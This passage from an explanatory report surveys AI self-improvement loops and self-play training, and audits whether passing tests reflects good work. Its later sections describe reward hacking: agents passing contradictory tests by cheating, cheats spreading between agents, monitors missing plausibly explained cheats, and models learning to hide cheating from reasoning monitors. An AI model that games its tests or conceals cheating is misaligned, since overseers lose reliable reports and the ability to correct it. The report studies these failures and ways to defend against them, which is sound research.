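They also let some of the bad programs through. Accuracy was 67.4% when they admitted none, 65.1% when they admitted 20% and 0.4% when they admitted 40%. At 40%, the average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse. In another run, they admitted no bad programs for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% when they admitted none throughout. Yet admitting 5% from the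 beginning had lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the effect of admitting a few bad programs may vary a lot between runs.

A strict gate prevented collapse, but the solver still stopped improving after about step 440. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems, and then more slowly by practising old ones. By the time it stopped improving, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the training set. Loosening the gate didn't help, so Pu and colleagues attribute the stall to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of the right difficulty.

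This fits what happened when Bailey and colleagues removed the guide. Lean rejected false proofs, but the proposer still drifted towards problems that taught the solver little. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* reports that Absolute Zero's proposer had a similar tendency, but towards trivial programs that return their input.

Wang and colleagues, whose measure of new learnable information appeared in the theory section, ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds each. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in every case. In one run that followed R-Zero's method, they also checked how varied the solver's answers were, using eight attempts at each of 500 held-out problems.

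| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The solver ended up much worse than it was in round 2, both on a typical attempt and on the best of eight attempts. By contrast, in Yue and colleagues' experiments, where people had supplied the correct answers, pass@1 kept rising while pass@k fell. This solver was learning from its own majority answers, and as its answers became less varied, it produced fewer alternatives that might have corrected the majority when it was wrong.

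In all six methods, the measure of new information fell below its warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two low readings in a row raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of what Wang and colleagues could have achieved by using the test results to choose the best version. Software can therefore stop a run before most of the accuracy is lost, but stopping doesn't make the model start improving again.

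The position paper on learnable information recommends using larger models or longer reasoning as the problems get harder, and adding new information from outside the loop. R-Zero and Absolute Zero partly support the advice about size. Larger models improved for longer in both, but in R-Zero models of every size eventually declined.

*MM-Zero* (2026) used self-generated problems to train a model that handles both images and text. The model's average on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising when the experiment ended after the fifth round, at 56.6%. This is encouraging, but some of Wang and colleagues' runs also seemed to be going well for several rounds before they declined.

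### What people supplied, and how long improvement lasted

"Zero data" in this research means training uses no outside problems or answers, but every system starts from a language model that has already learned from human text. People also chose the kind of problem, the reward and the rules for rejecting bad problems.

| System | What else people supplied | How long researchers observed improvement |
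| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | Three task types, a Python interpreter, a list of banned packages and one example program | More than 200 steps for the two larger coding models; the smallest levelled off |
| R-Zero | Instructions to write competition mathematics, a difficulty range and a penalty for repetition | One to three rounds, depending on model size, then a decline |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real repositories with the software they depend on | Throughout training |
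| Self-Guided Self-Play | Target theorems, Lean, and guide instructions revised after reading outputs | 200 rounds, with gains still continuing |
| Pu and colleagues' Python runs | A rule for admitting programs and 32 starting problems | About 440 steps, then stagnation |

Steps and rounds aren't comparable across systems. One round of R-Zero, for example, contains 15 training steps for the solver. Still, improvement in the table seems to have lasted longest where an outside scorer checked the answers and people had supplied a large stock of targets or code to work on.

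A small amount of human material can make the problems much more varied. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 queries and estimated how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0. When the prompts drew on a collection of 175 example tasks, the score rose to 29.1, above the collection's own 20.0. The score doesn't measure whether a solver would learn more from the queries.

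After their training loop stopped producing new information, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to the ones the model got wrong. The model's average on mathematics tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. Software selected the problems, so nobody had to rate the model's answers, but the loop now depended on outside material.

Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The interpreter checked only the answers, so nothing in the reward discouraged such passages. The researchers concluded that this kind of training still requires human oversight, even though it reduces the need for human-written problems.

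## Long runs in which programs rewrite programs

A loop can repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score well, without changing the model's weights. The program may be a solution to a problem or the agent's own scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold changes the agent that later rounds start from.

Programs that rewrite programs are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb in a form that other rules could edit, and it rated each rule by its contribution to useful discoveries. One new rule soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO discovered something valuable.

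### The search loop

Most current systems work roughly like this:

1. People supply a starting program, a goal and a scorer. The starting program is the first entry in an archive.
2. Ordinary software picks a program from the archive, usually favouring those with high scores.
3. A language model reads the program, often with a record of earlier attempts, and writes a changed version.
4. The scorer runs the new version and rates it.
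5. If the new version qualifies, the software adds it to the archive and returns to the second step.

An archive helps when a program has to get worse before it can get better. Suppose a program scores 50. Reorganising it would allow changes that raise the score to 70, but the reorganised version alone scores 45. A loop that keeps only the best program would discard that version, while a loop with an archive can return to it. The loop with an archive will also spend attempts on weaker programs that never lead to better ones.

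### Programs that solve somebody's problem

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses this loop to search for algorithms and mathematical constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes the scorer as "typically provided by the user". *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only top-ranked correct programs go back into the archive. The ranking also depends on properties such as program length, which keeps the archive varied.

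DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a faster low-level routine (a kernel) that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system slightly sped up development of its own successors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, classes such speedups as "anecdotes" about how far agents can accelerate AI research. That seems fair, since a list of successes doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

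These problems suit the loop because a computer can count multiplications or time a kernel, but writing the scorer can still take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that led to valid solutions. Many of these details became apparent only after the experiments had produced results. People were studying the loop's output and changing the scorer in response, even though they weren't rating each program.

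Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, applied a simpler loop to AI training in March 2026. His system, autoresearch, has an agent change the code that trains a small language model, run a short training session, and check the result. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unfamiliar text, so lower is better. The agent can edit only the training file and can't change the data preparation or the scoring (techntrek, 2026).

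*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11%. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports a drop from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Some of the gains came from correcting oversights, such as a missing scaling factor, and any one piece of code contains a limited number of oversights.

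The test on a larger model matters because a loop that tries hundreds of changes will keep some by luck. If 2% of useless changes looked helpful by chance, 700 experiments would produce about 14 false successes. The 11% gain shows that the 20 changes helped as a group, but not that each one did. Kahn's article doesn't mention any cheating, and the fixed scoring file ruled out the easiest kind. Kahn points out that the agent was improving a different, much smaller model, so it didn't become a better researcher as the run went on.

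### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) proposed a more ambitious design, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for a real agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system changes an agent's code, runs the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to an archive if it works and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

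The first agent could do little besides run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picked an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers that had few descendants. That agent's logs were used to propose one new feature, which the agent then added to its own code. New agents first attempted ten tasks. Those that passed this check attempted 50 more, and the best attempted another 140. The run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

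| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |

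On Polyglot, about two-thirds of the gain measured on 50 tasks remained on the full benchmark. The rest was probably luck or a fit to those particular tasks, and the rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench may include some of both. But the agent developed on SWE-bench also did well with a newer model and on Polyglot, so most of its gain looks real. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well.

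The agents made changes that an experienced engineer might make. They learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent performed about as well as the best verified open-source agent and worse than the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have closed that gap.

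The archive proved useful. At rounds 4 and 56, the line of agents that led to the final winner got worse before it got better. This suggests that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve, and Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found the same mismatch. Their search chooses which agent to rewrite by pooling its results with those of all its descendants:

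successes in the family / (successes + failures in the family)

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 4 and 5. Agent B passes only 5, but its children pass 7 and 6. The family rate is 15/30 for A and 18/30 for B, so the search will usually continue from B, although A itself scores higher.

#### AIDE²: eight days, 99 rewrites

Weco, a company that builds research agents, ran a similar loop on an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models, writing algorithms for contest-style problems, and improving the prompts and code of other agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called AIDE². Each candidate agent had the same dollar budget for a given task, so it couldn't raise its score by spending more.

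The system used two scores for each task. The candidate could see a public score while it worked, but the system used a private score, computed on other data, to decide whether to keep the rewrite. A candidate that tuned its solutions to quirks in the public data would raise its public score but not its private one.

In eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two repeat runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the number of improvements varies a lot between runs.

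Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that weren't used in the search. The final agent matched or beat Weco's product on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the original tasks didn't cover. But an earlier agent, from step 47, did best on weather forecasting and on a set of machine-learning competitions.

Two of the main changes affected how the agent uses its budget. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It favours strategies that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, much as AlphaZero's search does with moves. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full history, which made its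 prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

The agents cheated less as the run went on, although the loop didn't score this directly. Srikanth and colleagues had them speed up GPU kernels, scored each kernel on its own, and then checked whether the speedup held when the kernel ran in real model training. They counted reward hacking in 21 of 38 cases (55%) for the first agent, 15 (39%) for the agent from step 47, and 12 (32%) for the final one. Weco's product also had a 39% rate, only three cases more than the final agent, so the fall during the run is better evidence than the comparison with the product.

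One new rule in the final agent's code was meant to stop it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed a choice in the held-out runs. Another change repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed if one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it could have raised the agent's score without improving its solutions. It also means that the rewrites could affect how the system scored the agent's work.

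### Improving, and improving at improving

If an agent gains five points in every round, it goes from 20% to 70% in ten rounds without getting any better at making improvements, so this isn't yet recursive self-improvement. This matters for the claim about unlimited progress because improvements usually get harder to find, and an agent that doesn't get better at finding them should slow down.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that an agent can also get better at improving itself. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains came early and then tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents rewrote themselves, improved further. This makes sense for programming, since an agent that gets better at editing code also gets better at editing its own. There is no reason to expect the same in other subjects, since an agent that learned to write better poems, for example,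 would be no better at rewriting itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence on programming. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the whole program, including itself. The team ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot.

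Accuracy at predicting whether papers would be accepted rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. Part of this gain was trivial, since the first agent scored zero only because its answers weren't in the required format. But the hyperagents also added features that could help with any task, such as a record of scores across generations and notes on which changes had worked. One note was a warning that a recent change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers.

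To test whether these features made the hyperagents better at improving, Zhang and colleagues moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent unchanged, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran each version five times.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
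| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that it had become better at making improvements. The comparison somewhat exaggerates its advantage, because the starting agents again scored zero for using the wrong format, and a meta agent that never fixed the format would show no gain.

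The difference was much smaller in a longer experiment. Over 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience gave hyperagents a head start, but it isn't clear whether they got further because of it. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

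Srikanth and colleagues made a more direct comparison, which they call the ignition test. Weco's human-designed product had written all the rewrites during the main run of AIDE². In the test, the agent from step 47 wrote them in three new runs, and the product wrote them in three others. All six runs started by rewriting the same agent and lasted 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the product. The step-47 agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the product, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each program had only three runs.

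So the loop produced an agent that was better at research tasks but not measurably better at improving research agents. Both averages were very close to the main run's final score of 0.778. Perhaps scores on these tasks had little room left to rise by then, although 50 steps is too short a run to be sure.

Each of these systems also had parts that it couldn't change:

| System | Model's weights | Choice of agent to rewrite | Method of proposing changes | Tasks and scorer |
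| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed | Fixed rule | Fixed procedure for choosing a feature; the agent writes the code | Fixed |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Fixed | Fixed rule, using descendants' results | As above | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Fixed | Fixed rule in the main experiments | Editable | Fixed |
| AIDE² | Fixed | Always the best so far | Weco's product, in the main run | Fixed, apart from the repaired script |

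The constraint in the first column is the easiest to relax. *SIA-W* lets an agent rewrite its scaffold and then trains the model's weights on the same tasks. Compared with rewriting the scaffold alone, doing both added 16 percentage points on a legal classification task and cut the running time of GPU kernels by 19%. Changing the scorer is riskier, because an agent that controls its own scorer can make it more lenient.

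### Replacing the scorer: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed scorer stops being useful once it gives all the best candidates about the same score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose scorers improve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a theory in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

Each entry in the archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that score the results, and a meta agent that edits them all. For example, one agent writes scientific papers and another reviews them. The search works in stages:

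1. The system freezes one reviewer, which scores every writer until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agents produce new writers and new reviewers.
3. At the checkpoint, the current reviewer and its challengers judge a fixed set of human-written papers for which the correct answer is a conference's decision to accept or reject.
4. If a challenger does better, it becomes the frozen reviewer. In a tie, the current one stays.
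5. The system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, and the next stage begins.

The system compares reviewers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so that a reviewer can't win with a few lucky answers. With S correct answers and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which represents the plausible range of the true accuracy. A reviewer with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets about 64%. One with 40 out of 50 ranks higher, at about 69%, although its raw accuracy is lower.

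This doesn't guarantee that every replacement is an improvement, but it limits the damage. If each estimate is within η of a reviewer's true accuracy Q, and the system picks the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With errors of at most two percentage points, for instance, a new reviewer can be at most four points worse than the old one.

Erasing the old scores was necessary because when Iacob and colleagues kept them, a new reviewer hardly changed the agents' ranking. But erasing scores means repeating some evaluations, so the checkpoints get further apart, for example after 1, 2, 4 and 8 evaluations. Even if every checkpoint led to a full re-scoring, a run of 1,000 evaluations would need at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 repeats. Replacing the reviewer after every evaluation could require about 500,000.

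#### Gains in paper writing

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version of Hyperagents that used the Huxley search and a fixed reviewer. Four AI reviewers judged the papers that each system produced. The computation used in the search is measured in millions of tokens (fragments of text), with the model's output weighted more heavily than its input.

| Writer | Search cost | Sakana AI's reviewer | Hyperagents reviewer | Baseline's reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Average acceptance |
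| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, fixed reviewer | 42.5 | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Red Queen, similar cost | 44.6 | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| Red Queen, best found | 221.8 | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |

The Red Queen writers keep their advantage when their own reviewer's column is excluded, averaging 42% and 44% against the baseline's 26%. But the search had nearly stopped making progress, since five times the cost added less than two points, well within the margin of error. The reviewers also disagree widely, and no human reviewed the papers. The experiment therefore shows that the writer got better at satisfying several AI reviewers, including some it hadn't trained against, but not that its papers were better science.

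The baseline's reviewer also showed the familiar bias towards AI writing, accepting AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, the system collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them while still judging human-written papers correctly. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and judged 80% of the human papers correctly. The method assumes that all of the collected papers deserved rejection. That may be safe for now, but the method would penalise a reviewer for accepting any good paper among them.

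#### Mixed results on proofs

For Olympiad-level proofs, the fixed examples were solutions that people had already graded. The system found a more accurate grader than the baseline did, at a third of the search cost. The proof writers improved less clearly. Three AI graders marked their work out of 7:

| Proof writer | Search cost | Average grade | At least 6 out of 7 | Full marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
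| Hand-built system | – | 4.07 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Baseline, fixed grader | 21.5 | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, earlier agent | 37.9 | 3.73 | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best found | 88.0 | 4.33 | 61.7% | 48.3% |

The best Red Queen agent had the highest average, but the hand-built system produced more complete proofs. The averages have standard errors of about 0.4, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The Red Queen agent's lead over the hand-built system also disappears if the Red Queen's own grader is excluded, which leaves scores of 4.03 and 4.08. During the search, a proof counted as a success only if the current grader gave it full marks, yet most of the measured gain was in proofs that fell just short. The agent may have learned partly to satisfy its own grader, and the other graders didn't always agree with that grader.

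#### A second opinion on code

The system also helped where good tests already existed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system's agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, compared with 75.0% for the baseline's agent and 68.8% for the model in a simple scaffold. The two searches performed about equally well at the same cost, but the baseline then stopped finding better agents while the Red Queen system continued to find them. At high reasoning effort, the difference between the two agents fell to 3.6 points.

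The tests still determined each programmer agent's success, and a replaceable code reviewer added a second score. In this run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so work on one often improved the other.

#### The limit set by the fixed examples

In a post explaining the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed examples limit it. The examples keep the scorers from drifting, but they also tie the scorers to what the examples can measure. Suppose the system were developing a reviewer for median functions, and none of its fixed examples involved a list of even length. A reviewer that accepted the faulty median function could still score perfectly on them. A challenger that detected the fault could only tie with it, and in a tie the current reviewer stays.

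They propose to solve this by adding other objectives, like the reward for rejecting AI-written papers, and using the fixed examples mainly as a safeguard. They say that how far this can go is an open question, and that they haven't yet tested at scale whether the benefits build up over longer runs. The system also still depends on feedback that people gave in advance. The conference decisions and proof grades are judgments of particular pieces of work, and a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it agrees with them more often.

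## Audits of the score: when passing tests is not good work

Most of the programming gains described so far were measured by automatic tests. An audit compares these scores with a slower and better judgment, usually that of experienced programmers. It may find that the tests accept bad work or reject good work, or that the agent broke the rules of the task to get its score.

### Passing code that maintainers would not accept

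Maintainers of a software project usually read a proposed change, called a pull request or PR, before merging it into the project. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified only runs tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

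Such reviews are partly subjective, so METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

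Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rate may be quite different for current agents.

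For a self-improvement loop, it matters even more whether the score and the quality of the work rise together. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but the evidence for this difference is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Correct code that the tests reject

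OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the opposite problem, correct work that fails the tests. OpenAI selected the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
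| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions |
| Tests check for things the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest possible fair score would be about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the task had left out. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, so a pass on a faulty problem may only show that the model had memorized the answer.

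METR found this problem much less often. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work for only one of them. The samples probably explain much of the difference, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI also asked whether the tests could reject correct work, while METR asked whether they had done so in particular cases.

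OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

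The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, the broken ones it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from tests that are too easy. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete work as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Other passes may come from memory, luck or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

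Faulty tasks also waste training. The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A loop that concentrates on its failures would therefore spend much of its effort on tasks nobody could pass fairly. The team had an AI judge remove faulty tasks before training, which improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. On tasks that people had labelled, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91–95% for recognising unclear instructions but 75–81% for recognising tests that didn't match the instructions.

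### Agents that break the rules to pass

An ordinary test result doesn't show whether the agent passed honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for 103 contest problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified issues to contradict the written task. For example, a test might expect 3 where the description implies 2. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so any pass means that the agent cheated.

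When each task's tests contained one wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the software issues but only 2.9% of the contest problems. These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where they can usually pass honestly. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the working conditions, using tasks with two contradictory tests:

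| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest instructions instead of the loosest | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Software issues | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Software issues | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Software issues | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

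The last row is the most relevant to self-improvement loops. Feedback raised the average score on the original, solvable issues from 80% to 83%, but it also increased cheating on the impossible ones. An agent whose honest attempt has failed may be more inclined to cheat. Clear instructions and an option to stop reduced cheating a lot in some cases, but the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

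### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in ImpossibleBench worked alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the benchmark's contest problems to test whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code from the previous round and a label showing whether the scorer had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

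Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked best before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

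Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, and the record may give agents a working method they would not have found themselves. There is evidence for both. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 4 of 68 cheated when that sentence was left out. Most agents also copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected, even though that label gave no permission.

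The experiments were unusually favourable to cheating, because every correct program failed the faulty test, so the record contained no honest successes. The habit of cheating also carried over only partly. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

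Many self-improvement loops create similar conditions because they keep whatever scored well and show it to the agent that writes the next version. One accepted cheat could then influence many later attempts. But in AIDE², which selected agents by private scores, cheating became less common during the run.

### Penalties that teach agents to hide cheating

People can sometimes detect cheating by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Vaid summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read an agent's reasoning and the monitor's verdict formed part of the training reward. Under heavy training, the agent continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention. Vaid also cites a 2026 experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which a model learned to conceal its cheating even though the penalty applied only to its final actions. The concealed cheating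 carried over to new tasks. A loop that penalises the cheating it finds therefore risks losing the evidence that written reasoning provides.

### Remedies

*The Verification Horizon* describes three qualities that a scorer needs, and argues that the usual scorers each lack at least one:

| Scorer | Cheap enough for training? | Measures what people want? | Hard to exploit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
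| Unit tests | Yes | Only a small part of it | Fairly |
| Model judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Most remedies therefore combine several scorers. *Hidden tests* are the most direct defence against cheating. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but lowered scores on the original tasks, probably because agents lost useful information. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored scores on the original tasks but prevented only some kinds of cheating. A sensible compromise is to show the agent some tests and score it on others. But a loop that uses the same hidden tests to choose among thousands of attempts will gradually overfit to them, so its owner also needs a separate test that isn't used for choosing. Hidden tests can also be faulty, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

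*Stronger tests* catch more wrong programs, as the experiments with extra tests in the first section showed, but they can also reject more correct ones. If each test had a 1% chance of requiring something the task description didn't mention, a suite of 50 would have a 39% chance of containing at least one such test. Whoever adds tests should therefore check that several different correct solutions pass them.

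A *separate scorer* prevents the agent from tampering with the scoring. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, copies the agent's work into a separate container and tests it there. Most of its scorers also retest features from earlier steps, so an agent usually can't pass by breaking its previous work. When the task is to make code faster, the reward is

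r = c × v

where c is 1 if the output is correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds a set threshold. Either is 0 otherwise, so a fast but wrong program earns nothing.

A second model can look for cheating that the tests miss. In ImpossibleBench, model monitors detected 86–89% of cheats on contest problems, but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. One monitor accepted a cheat because the agent had described it as a way to stay compatible with older versions. The cheats that get past a monitor are probably those with the most convincing explanations, and a self-improvement loop that keeps them may produce more cheats like them.

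*Human spot checks* can estimate how often bad work gets past all these defences. If 2% of accepted work is bad, a random sample of 100 items has an 87% chance of including at least one bad item. If a sample of 300 contains none, the true rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. This takes far less work than rating every output, but the reviewers need enough skill and time to recognise bad work. A single reviewer's opinion is also an imperfect standard, since METR's maintainers approved only 68% of changes that their own projects had already accepted.

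### Can scorers improve along with agents?

The Qwen team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed scorer can remain effective as agents improve. An agent that trains long enough on an imperfect score will learn to exploit its faults, so the scorer has to improve too. This is a serious problem for tests and judges that only approximate what somebody wants, but not for the rules of chess, which define the goal completely.

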